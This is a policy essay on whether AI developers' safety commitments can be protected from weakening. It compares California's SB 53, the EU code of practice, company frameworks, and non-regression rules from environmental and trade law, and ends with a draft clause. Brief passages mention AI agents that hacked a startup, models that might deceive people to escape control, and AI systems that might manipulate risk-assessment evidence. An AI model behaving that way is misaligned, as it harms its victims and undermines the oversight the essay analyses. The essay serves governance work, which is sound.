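### Whether a firm would tighten as fast if it couldn't go back

OpenAI's two pauses were unsuitable for a one-way rule, because a pause that can't end amounts to giving up the work. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, gave no end date for the August pause, saying in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. Whether a one-way rule should apply to a lasting safeguard, such as the monitoring, is a harder question.

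Suppose monitoring costs a company $20 million a month. Just after a breach, the company expects monitoring to prevent $30 million of damage to its business each month. After three months, better isolation reduces that benefit to $10 million a month. If the company can stop whenever it likes, it starts at once, gains $30 million over the three months and then stops. If it can never stop, it gains the same $30 million but then loses $10 million every month, or $210 million by the end of the second year. In that case, it would do better to install something cheaper or to study the problem first.

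The company breaks even if the stated end date is six months away and keeps the whole gain if it is three months away. An end date therefore makes quick action easier. But the company counts only its own benefits. If monitoring also spares other companies $15 million of damage a month, the company would still let it expire after three months, even though in the fourth month it is worth $25 million and costs $20 million.

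A review date would probably work better than automatic expiry. The safeguard would continue after that date unless the company published evidence that the danger had passed or that another measure worked as well, and an independent reviewer agreed. The company could still drop a useless measure, but it would be a little slower to adopt new safeguards than if they expired automatically.

There is little evidence on this. OpenAI acted within weeks, but it was free to reverse its measures, so its speed doesn't show what it would have done under a permanent rule. It was also under heavy pressure, and doing nothing after its agents had hacked another company would have hurt the company too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI did not see the changes only as a response to the breach. A permanent rule would probably have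 delayed the monitoring most, because monitoring is expensive and nobody yet knows how well it will work on later models.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a more general reason to expect delay. He argues that research on AI risks could take decades to mature, so companies should publish rough commitments early and correct them as they learn. They can't do that if every correction has to make the commitments stricter. His argument supports a right to withdraw measures that fail, but not a right to do so without explanation.

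OpenAI bases its internet ban on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so progress in those areas could serve as a condition for lifting it. If the company also stated what evidence of progress would be enough, outsiders could later check whether it had lifted the ban for that reason or because a rival was catching up. Anthropic's training delay has an end date that the company can extend, which suits a pause because outsiders know when to ask for an explanation.

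### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. The framework set capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", for autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research.

The company revised the framework in February 2025. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reports that the new version added guidelines on securing models, updated procedures against misuse, and measures for models that might deceive people to escape their control. It also dropped autonomy as a separate category. According to METR, the framework by then covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive models, and included conditions for halting both deployment and development.

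A third version, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework because it did not fit its definition of severe harm. Since the two developers reached opposite conclusions about the same danger, it is hard to see either decision as based on the science alone.

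In the February 2025 version, Google also said that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Its reason was that these safeguards do society much less good unless everyone with similar models uses them, so it presented them as recommendations to the whole industry.

Security against theft is the clearest example. If five companies have equally dangerous models and one has weak security, a thief will steal from that one, and the expensive defences at the other four protect the public much less. But Google's reservation is broader than OpenAI's clause. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system, announce its own adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than that rival's. Google's wording includes no such trigger or conditions, so the company could decline to adopt a safeguard just because others had not adopted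 it yet.

A common rule would remove much of the need for these reservations. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed that developers submit their models for shared testing up to 30 days before release, in a scheme that would start as voluntary and might later become mandatory (Business Standard, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*). OpenAI has called for shared capability thresholds that a developer could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, so that cautious companies aren't at a commercial disadvantage (РБК-Україна, *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*).

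### Weaker application of an unchanged text

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three cases in which a developer interpreted its framework leniently without changing it. She draws on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, so she writes as a critic.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High for cyberattacks. The framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses such a model widely inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods. The requirement itself contains no such limit, but the explanation of the risk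 beside it mentions long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI's reading a weak basis. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure that ability, so on its own reading it couldn't reliably tell when the requirement applied.

The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new risk evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about such an evaluation, a Google spokesperson said that the evaluation of the older model applied, and later that the company had carried out additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this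 new model, which is plausible but unproven.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a number. Under its framework of August 2025, it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49 per cent.

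xAI never raised its limit, so a rule against weakening the text would not have caught the release. The number did make the problem easy to see, since anyone could compare 71.9 with 50. In the OpenAI case, critics had to interpret the wording of a requirement, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the model went out.

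## What laws and codes require when a developer changes its framework

Under SB 53, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a release like xAI's could now lead to a fine. But the developer writes that framework itself and may replace it with a weaker one. The European Union's code of practice sets a minimum that rises with industry practice and can also fall with it.

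| Question | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| May a developer weaken its framework? | Yes | Yes, but not below the "state of the art" |
| Must it ever strengthen its framework? | No, it must only review it every year | Yes, if the state of the art has risen |
| Who learns of a change? | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days |
| What explanation must it give? | A justification for any material change | A record of how and why the text changed |

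### California's duty to explain

The main duties in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or safeguards, so a developer can comply with modest ones.

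A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Companies were already expected to publish reasons under the Seoul commitments, but faced no penalty for failing to do so.

Suppose the invented company's framework promises six weeks of outside testing, but a model gets only two. The company has violated SB 53, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If the company first changes the promise to two weeks and explains that six were slow and expensive, it has complied. SB 53 requires no evidence to justify weakening a safeguard, whereas the Costa Rican judges wanted technical studies before the legislature shrank a wildlife refuge.

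The law also sets no standard for a developer's justification, gives nobody the power to approve or reject it, and doesn't delay the change while officials read it. A developer can be fined for publishing no justification but probably not for publishing a bad one, although the attorney general might argue that an empty sentence doesn't count as a justification.

A dishonest justification is riskier for the company than admitting that it wanted to save money. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If the company claimed that the last four weeks of testing had never found anything, but its own records listed three dangerous flaws from those weeks, it could be fined for that claim.

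However, someone would have to find those records. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 also doesn't require an audit. A developer has to describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't have to involve any.

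The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation. A cut in testing isn't a violation if the company openly explains it, so an employee who reports such a cut to the state is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

The one-million-dollar fine is also small, at 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the main duties cover. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so if a company tests ten models too briefly, a court might find ten violations or one.

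Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote in December 2025 that the law keeps developers from abandoning such commitments "quietly". That is accurate, but developers can still abandon them publicly. SB 53 requires a developer to keep its current commitments until it publishes different ones, and leaves readers to judge the new ones.

### Europe's moving minimum

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. In the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework and updating it so that it remains at least state-of-the-art.

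The meaning of that phrase depends partly on what other developers do. The Code defines *best practice* as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risks "at any given point in time". The *state of the art* is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, reads this as a duty to meet and exceed best practice.

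Read literally, that would be an endless progression duty. Once every developer exceeded the accepted practice, the better practice would become the accepted one, and they would all have to exceed it again. The Code's recitals soften this a little by allowing a developer to use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

Suppose five signatories each test their models for two weeks. Four move to six weeks, and researchers confirm that the longer tests catch many more dangerous flaws. The fifth never promised more than two weeks, but its framework is now out of date and the company has to improve it. It doesn't have to copy the others exactly, because the Code recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. That makes the requirement closer to an outcome-level rule.

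This duty eases the fear that rivals will exploit a careful company, since a signatory that improves its safeguards can expect other signatories to catch up. However, as with the Japanese television rule, a developer that finds an excellent but expensive safeguard may prefer not to publicise it, in case it becomes a requirement.

If all five signatories return to two weeks of testing because testing has become too expensive, six weeks is no longer the accepted practice, and best practice may fall to two. The state of the art should fall more slowly, because it also includes research, and the evidence for longer tests is as good as before. Regulators could rely on that evidence, but the developers would reply that a method nobody uses can hardly be state of the art. The Code has no fixed baseline date that would settle the argument.

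A company acting alone is less free to lower its standards. If it tests for six weeks while the state of the art is four, it may cut its testing to four weeks but no further. The Code therefore limits one company lowering its standards better than it limits the whole industry doing so together. Williams and Freund saw the danger of an industry-wide decline in Anthropic's 2026 revision.

Another commitment in the Code depends less on industry practice. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, even if every developer has shortened its tests. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could relax them along with its tests, though it has to justify the criteria in its framework.

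The Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft, unless a model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. As downloadable models improve, a developer can therefore drop this protection from its older models without breaking the Code. This seems reasonable, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one.

### Updates, records and enforcement

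Once a signatory has put a model on the market, it must assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident or near miss. It must also examine whether it has followed the framework, and record any failures and the reasons for them. This record could expose lenient readings of an unchanged text, like those Gallagher described, if the company admitted that they were failures. The Code doesn't require the company to publish the assessment.

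In the EU, every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The company must send the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. It must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public in California may therefore see a justification that is not published in Europe, although European regulators can read details that the company may redact in California. The company doesn't need permission in either place before the change takes effect.

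The Commission can act after a developer changes its framework. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. A recall would cost a developer far more than a Californian fine, so even a small chance of a recall could make it more cautious about weakening a safeguard.

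Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has obeyed the AI Act. But a company that leaves the Code is still bound by the Act and must show compliance another way. By contrast, the United States cancelled its climate pledges by leaving the Paris Agreement.

The Code may also change. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, issued when the Commission published the final text, called for regular reviews of the chapter, for instance every two years. A review could weaken the chapter, or it could turn a widely accepted safeguard into an explicit requirement that would still apply if companies later stopped using the safeguard.

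### When a new model counts as similarly safe

The Code's most detailed comparison between old and new protection concerns models rather than frameworks. If a signatory's model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*, the signatory doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to monitor the model after release, update its report to the AI Office every six months, or publish a summary of the report.

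The new model has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- On relevant quick benchmarks, the model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

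Suppose a developer's current model scores 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and a cheaper new model scores 58. The new model probably qualifies if its filters and uses stay the same. If the developer removes a filter, however, the model could fail the third condition despite its lower score.

The reference model must usually have passed a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. But a model already on the market when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 can serve as the reference without meeting either condition, as long as the developer has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

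Small increases in capability can also add up here. Each new model may be slightly more capable than its reference and, once it has passed its own assessment, can apparently become the reference for the next. After five such steps, the latest model could be much more capable than the first without any model having failed the comparison. Developers have to include a safety margin for uncertainty, but the Code doesn't require them to add up the increases. Keeping the first model as the reference would solve this.

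With some changes, the three conditions could also be used to test revisions that weaken a framework. A company that wanted to shorten its outside tests would have to show that the change created no new route to harm, that the shorter tests caught as many planted flaws as the longer ones, and that it knew of no other reason to expect more risk. SB 53 requires a justification but doesn't require the company to show any of these things.

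### Laws modelled on industry practice

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU rules and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American states have enacted the more modest proposals, which mirror what the industry already does, while the most demanding ones have won little support.

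A law that copies current practice can keep careless companies from falling far behind. It is less able to stop safeguards from weakening across the industry if it only requires companies to publish a framework and doesn't require the safeguards inside it. An audit requirement would let an auditor with access to company records check whether the facts in a published justification were true, which publication alone doesn't allow. The auditor still couldn't reject a reason that was true but inadequate unless the law set a standard for adequacy.

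### Why Anthropic keeps two frameworks

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. In version 3.0 of that policy, Anthropic said it wanted to focus on its most central measures instead of covering every legal obligation.

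Anthropic's compliance framework and voluntary policy have different scopes. In a July 2026 summary, Anthropic lists cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation among the risks in the compliance framework. The voluntary policy has no threshold for any of these. A combined document would be longer, and lawyers would have to consider whether each ambitious sentence could lead to a fine.

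Critics say the enforceable document makes a weaker promise. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, complains that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage this risk, but they can do so accurately without promising anything specific. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says the separate framework is needed for flexibility. Amodei also replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

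The gap between a developer's compliance framework and its voluntary policy resembles binding overhang in trade, which is the gap between the maximum tariff a country has committed to and the lower tariff it charges. Anthropic's pause promise was in its voluntary policy, so SB 53's duty to justify changes probably didn't apply when the company dropped the promise in February 2026, though it published its reasons anyway.

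A court may not fully accept a separation between a developer's SB 53 framework and its voluntary safety policy. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy. The attorney general could argue that a developer can't choose which of its policies counts as the framework. The ban on misleading statements applies in either case, since it covers any claim about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

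The two documents are consistent with the idea that companies promise less when a promise is enforceable, but they don't prove it. OpenAI also wrote a separate governance framework for its legal duties, which fits the same idea. But the fine alone is a weak explanation. If a company thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will break a promise and pay the full $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, which is trivial for a business this size. A public lawsuit or a recall in Europe might worry it more. Convenience may explain much of the rest.

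Two documents may even be better for the public than one. If Anthropic had put everything into a single enforceable text, it might have weakened all its promises to what its lawyers could accept. With a separate policy, it can still promise more, although mainly its reputation holds it to those promises. But readers who know that California enforces "the framework" could easily assume that this means the better-known policy.

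A legal minimum would reduce under-pledging, because a developer could not avoid the minimum by moving a promise into its voluntary policy. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal law with a minimum set of standards, but it wanted them to be lightweight and adaptable and opposed locking in specific technical methods. This flexibility would allow better tests, but it might also leave the minimum too vague to stop developers from weakening their commitments.

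### Federal law and the loss of state duties

Congress could remove the protection that California's SB 53 provides. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal law without similar duties could end the requirement that developers justify changes to their frameworks, or even the requirement that they follow them. Developers could then abandon their promises more easily, even if they hadn't changed the wording.

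In a June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic said Congress should override state laws on catastrophic AI risk only if it enacts a rigorous federal system that meets or exceeds the strongest measures in the proposal, and only for the specific functions it has taken over. This condition works like a one-way rule, but its baseline is Anthropic's proposal rather than the state law being overridden. If California had a stricter duty than Anthropic had proposed, Congress could weaken it and still satisfy the condition.

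Critics accuse Anthropic of later supporting a weaker trade. According to Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thinks the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He also thinks it would have replaced so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

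## The cases compared: what is protected, from what baseline, and who judges

The table puts the main cases side by side.

| Rule | What it protects | Baseline | Exceptions | Who must prove what | Who judges | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Environment Code | Environmental protection, against weaker decrees | Rules in force just before | New scientific knowledge | Government: an exempted class of projects is harmless | Conseil d'État | Half of the challenged changes fell in 2017 |
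| French Charter for the Environment | Legal guarantees, against Parliament | Existing law | General interest, if proportionate | Parliament: a reason and limits | Conseil constitutionnel | Insecticide exemptions survived in 2020 and apparently 2026, but fell in 2025 |
| Belgian Constitution | Level of protection | Existing law, including scheduled steps | General interest | Challenger: the cut is significant. Legislature: its reasons | Constitutional Court | Delay to the Brussels car ban suspended, eight months late |
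| Costa Rican law | Protected land | Existing boundaries | Reductions that studies justify | Legislature: the studies | Constitutional Chamber | Cut to a refuge struck down |
| UN social rights covenant | Social rights | Protection before the cut | Justified cuts | State: its justification | UN committee, which can only criticise | Rarely used |
| Latvian Constitution | Pensions | Pensions before the cut | Cuts with no milder alternative | State: it studied alternatives | Constitutional Court | 2009 cuts annulled |
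| Clean Water Act | Each permit's limits | Previous permit | Six, above a floor | Discharger: an exception applies | Permit officials | Relief for hardship, but officials can lower the floor |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Public health | In dispute | None | EPA: health protection is no weaker | Federal courts | No ruling on the four PFAS limits by early October 2026 |
| US appliance law | Efficiency figures | Last published figure | None | Challenger: the new figure is weaker | Federal courts | One standard restored, others redefined or cancelled |
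| Paris Agreement | National pledges | Previous pledge | None stated, but parties may leave | Nobody has a formal burden | Nobody can reject a pledge | Late pledges, and a slower combined pace in the third round |
| CAFTA-DR | Enforcement of labour law | Existing law | Reasonable discretion | Complainant: repeated failures that affected trade | Arbitral panel | Complainant lost after nine years |
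| EU-UK agreement | Overall level of protection | End of 2020 | Gains in the same area | Complainant: a weakening that affected trade | Expert panel | Apparently unused |
| CPTPP | Openness of each listed law | Law just before the change | Reserved sectors | Complainant: the law is less open | Arbitrators | Governments reserved whole sectors |
| California's SB 53 | Compliance with the current framework | Current text | Any change with a published reason | Developer: only that it published one | Attorney general and courts | In force since January 2026 |
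| EU code of practice | State-of-the-art safety | Current state of the art | Equally safe methods | Developer: its risks are acceptable | AI Office | Enforceable through the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Anthropic's policy | Safeguards against weapons misuse | First classifiers, and February 2026 protections | "Specifics may change" | Anthropic gives its reasons | Its own board | Safeguards kept, pause promise dropped |
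| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards for dangerous models | Current text | Careless rivals | OpenAI: overall risk is not meaningfully higher | Its own leadership | Looser text in 2025, stricter practice in 2026 |

The judge's power seems to matter more than the strictness of the wording. The UN committee and the Latvian court ask similar questions about cuts, but only the court can annul one. The Paris duty of progression is worded more strictly than either body's test, yet nobody can reject a pledge that breaches it. But an independent judge isn't enough. The complaint against Guatemala failed because it did not meet the trade requirement, and the Conseil constitutionnel asked for very little evidence on the insecticides in 2020. The Costa Rican legislature, by contrast, lost because it had no studies.

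Rules with exceptions and absolute rules also lead to different disputes. Officials who are allowed to weaken protection for a good reason tend to do it openly and defend the reason, as in Latvia. Officials who are never allowed to weaken it argue that they haven't, as the EPA does by disputing the baseline and the Energy Department did by redefining "showerhead". The Brussels case fits this pattern less well, because Belgian law allows exceptions, yet the result still depended partly on whether a ban that hadn't taken effect counted as protection.

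A one-way rule rarely restrains a body that can repeal it. The Belgian and Latvian legislatures were bound by theirs because each rule was in the constitution and a court enforced it. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be a statute, or a contract with someone who would refuse to release the company from it.

The table leaves out plans that officials dropped on legal advice, so it probably understates what the rules achieve.

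### Replacing a misuse classifier

Suppose the invented company has a *misuse classifier*, a separate AI model that reads each conversation and blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The company wants to replace it with monitoring. The main model would answer requests without this check, a second system would review stored conversations every few minutes, and the company would close suspicious accounts. Biologists with legitimate questions would get fewer refusals.

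Under a measure-level rule, the company may add the monitoring but must keep the classifier. An outsider can check this by sending the classifier a fixed set of test requests and comparing the share it blocks with last year's.

The difficulty is that these safeguards age quickly. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic ran contests for outside testers from 20 April to 11 September 2026, so its three generations of biological weapons classifier all came within five months. A rule that named the April version would have been obsolete by the autumn. Protecting classifiers in general would have lasted longer, but would still have prevented Anthropic from replacing them with a better safeguard of another kind.

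A smaller project shows the same problem. Anthropic had promised a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that the company can trace them to a particular set of weights. After building it, the company renamed the work "inference verification", because it wanted to be sure that nobody had tampered with the outputs and the old name suggested only one of several ways to do that. A strict measure-level rule would have committed the company to the first technique it thought of.

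An outcome-level rule lets the company switch from the classifier to monitoring if the public is at least as safe afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon. The classifier stops 990 of them, so 10 get the help they wanted. With monitoring, 40 get part of an answer before the company closes their accounts. If one in ten of those 40 has learned enough to continue, the number of people who get enough help falls from 10 to 4, and the switch improves safety. If half have, the number rises to 20. The break-even share is one in four, and I doubt that anyone can estimate the true share well enough to tell whether it is higher or lower.

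The estimate can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with biology. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", and acknowledges that offering it to everyone would greatly hamper misuse detection. A classifier can block a request without storing it, but monitoring that relies on stored conversations would miss these customers entirely. If 100 of the 1,000 attempts came through such accounts, the switch would let through at least ten times as many as before.

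The developer usually makes the estimate itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway.

It is also hard to compare one estimate with the next. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, many of them worded in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". If "very unlikely" became "unlikely" in the next report, readers couldn't tell whether the risk had grown or the writers had become more careful. Counting work done doesn't help much either. The training delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei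 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, but readers can't tell from that number alone how much harder its models have become to steal.

Outside review helps but leaves open who has the last word. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but still agreed that the risk was low. An outcome-level rule would have to specify whether such a mixed review counts as a pass. Amodei has proposed independently audited risk reports, but Mowshowitz asks who would decide whether they are good enough and worries that a company determined to game them could do so fairly easily.

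### When every safeguard stays and the risk still rises

A company can also obey a measure-level rule while the danger grows. In the next table, which uses invented figures, a company keeps the same classifier for three models. The classifier always stops 99 per cent of the 1,000 attempts, but each new model gives better help to the 10 people who get through.

| Model | People who get through | Chance that one of them carries out an attack | Expected attacks | Share that may get through if risk is to stay at its first level |
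|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | One in 1,000 years | 1% |
| Second | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | One in 200 years | 0.2% |
| Third | 10 | 1 in 500 | One in 50 years | 0.05% |

The company has weakened nothing, and the risk is twenty times what it was.

The extra risk comes from releasing a more capable model, not from the classifier, which by the third model prevents twenty times as many attacks as it did at first. An outcome-level rule would therefore restrict releases as well as changes to safeguards, because the company couldn't release the third model until it had cut the share of attacks that get through from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. That is a far heavier commitment than keeping the filters on, so a company that understood this would have a strong reason to promise less than it could deliver, or to define the outcome loosely.

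Anthropic's current policy mixes the two approaches. Its promise about its own weapons safeguards names classifiers but lets the specifics change. For the whole industry, it recommends an outcome, which is that developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer could support that argument with restrictions on the model, quick detection of misuse, or both, so the switch to monitoring might satisfy the recommendation. The switch might still break Anthropic's own promise, because it is unclear from the policy whether the classifier is one of the "specifics" that can change.

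American nuclear regulation takes a middle course. Nuclear plant operators must keep an emergency plan, and the rules protect the plan's *emergency planning functions*. Federal regulations define these as the capabilities or resources necessary to prepare for and respond to a radiological emergency (eCFR). A change reduces the plan's effectiveness if it leaves the operator less able to perform one of these functions. An operator could replace one radio system with another without permission if its own analysis found that crews could communicate just as well. An operator must get permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making a change that reduces effectiveness, and NRC (2009) guidance requires operators to request it as a licence amendment.

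Even here, the same guidance had to clarify what a "decrease in effectiveness" was. A proposal on the agency's website, *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, would drop the test. Operators could then make any change without prior approval, but would report it within 30 days and keep the records for inspectors. This is close to California's approach to AI frameworks.

For the invented company, the function might be to stop people with basic training from getting useful help with a biological weapon. Testers could run the classifier and the monitoring against the same 1,000 simulated attempts, without guessing how many real attackers exist or what rivals will do. They would still have to judge how useful a partial answer is, but protecting the function seems to me the best approach for technical safeguards. The company could replace the existing measure only after someone independent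 confirmed that the new one does the same job.

### Protecting procedures

A company could also promise not to weaken its procedures, such as outside review, publication and channels for employees to report problems. Procedures probably go out of date more slowly than technical safeguards because they depend less on how a model works. Anthropic's first policy in 2023 required it to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Williams and Freund trace that duty through to version 2.2, and it remains in version 3.4. But in October 2024, after 13 months, Anthropic replaced its technical rules on a sixfold safety buffer and on how much computing power to use to bring out a model's abilities in tests, because specific methods may become outdated.

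Some procedures also contain numbers that can become outdated. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and much more can happen in six months if AI research speeds up. It partly addresses this by doing extra analyses when it deploys a significantly more capable model. Reporting channels have a different weakness, because they rely on employees noticing problems. Anthropic warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. Employees would then have fewer chances to notice problems.

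A company can also follow every procedure and still make a bad decision. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, but not of whether the results were good.

Still, a strict one-way rule is less risky for reporting and review procedures than for technical safeguards, because publishing an unnecessary report does little harm compared with running an obsolete security system for years. Cutting these procedures can occasionally be right, for instance to prevent leaks. But outsiders need published baselines and a reviewer before they can apply any other one-way rule, so I would protect these procedures first.

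### Safeguards in use and promises about future models

A rule that covers only safeguards already in use avoids the objection that nobody knows what future models will require. Anthropic similarly still uses AI Safety Levels, with their specific controls, to describe how it protects existing models, but found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" for future ones. A company that promises to keep its current safeguards also knows at least roughly what they cost, so it has less reason to promise too little.

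A rule that also covers promises addresses a different objection, that a promise is worth little if the company can drop it just before it has to act. A rule limited to safeguards in use would not have applied when Anthropic dropped its pause promise. Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them made later coordination between developers and governments harder. For example, someone who took a job at Anthropic partly because of the pause promise can't easily undo that choice.

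A company can get around a rule that covers only installed safeguards by delaying their installation, and a rule that covers promises by making them vague. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". It is hard to see how any rule could hold the company to that, because only Anthropic knows what it believes.

The protection could instead get stronger as the model gets closer. At first, the company could withdraw a promise about a future model after giving notice and reasons. The full rule would apply once the company started training a model that it or an independent reviewer expected to reach the relevant capability threshold. By then the company would know much more about the cost of the safeguard, and the public would soon need it. The reviewer's forecast matters because a company that wanted to keep its freedom to withdraw could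 delay forecasting that its model would reach the threshold.

### What a workable clause has to specify

The clause needs to name the functions it protects and the tests for them, or the parties will argue about the baseline, as they did over drinking water. It has to cover safeguards that a company adopted outside its framework, where OpenAI put its newest ones. It should count a new definition or an easier test as a change, and assess small cuts by their combined effect. It also has to state the permitted exceptions, the minimum that applies even under those exceptions, who reviews the evidence, and when a change takes effect. The clause also needs some protection against being weakened or removed.

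A short draft might read:

1. The company publishes a register of its safeguards against severe risks, wherever it adopted them. The register states each safeguard's function, its test results and the minimum that always applies. Only the reviewer sees details that would help an attacker.
2. The company may add or strengthen a safeguard at any time. It may register a new safeguard as a trial of up to six months, and may end the trial freely.
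3. A change is a weakening if the company would perform a function less well than the register records. New definitions, interpretations and tests count as changes. If a test changes, the company runs both versions on both safeguards. The reviewer considers all changes from the past two years together.
4. The company may replace a safeguard if the reviewer confirms that the replacement performs the function at least as well.
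5. The company may weaken a safeguard, but not below its minimum, if the reviewer confirms that the danger has passed, or that events outside the company's control have made the safeguard impracticable and no milder change would do. It restores the safeguard when the reason ends.
6. The company publishes its evidence 60 days before a change under paragraph 4 or 5, and waits for the reviewer's decision. If keeping a safeguard would itself cause serious harm, the company may suspend it at once for up to 30 days.
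7. Before releasing a more capable model, the company publishes an estimate, which the reviewer has checked, of whether risk has risen under the existing safeguards. If it has, the company strengthens them or explains why it will release the model anyway.
8. Paragraphs 3 to 6 cover a promise about a future model once the company starts training a model that it or the reviewer expects to reach the threshold. Before then, the company may withdraw the promise after 60 days' notice with reasons.
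9. The company does not reduce outside review, publication or employees' reporting channels unless the reviewer agrees that the reduction makes the public safer.
10. The company gives 12 months' notice before it weakens this clause or replaces the reviewer.

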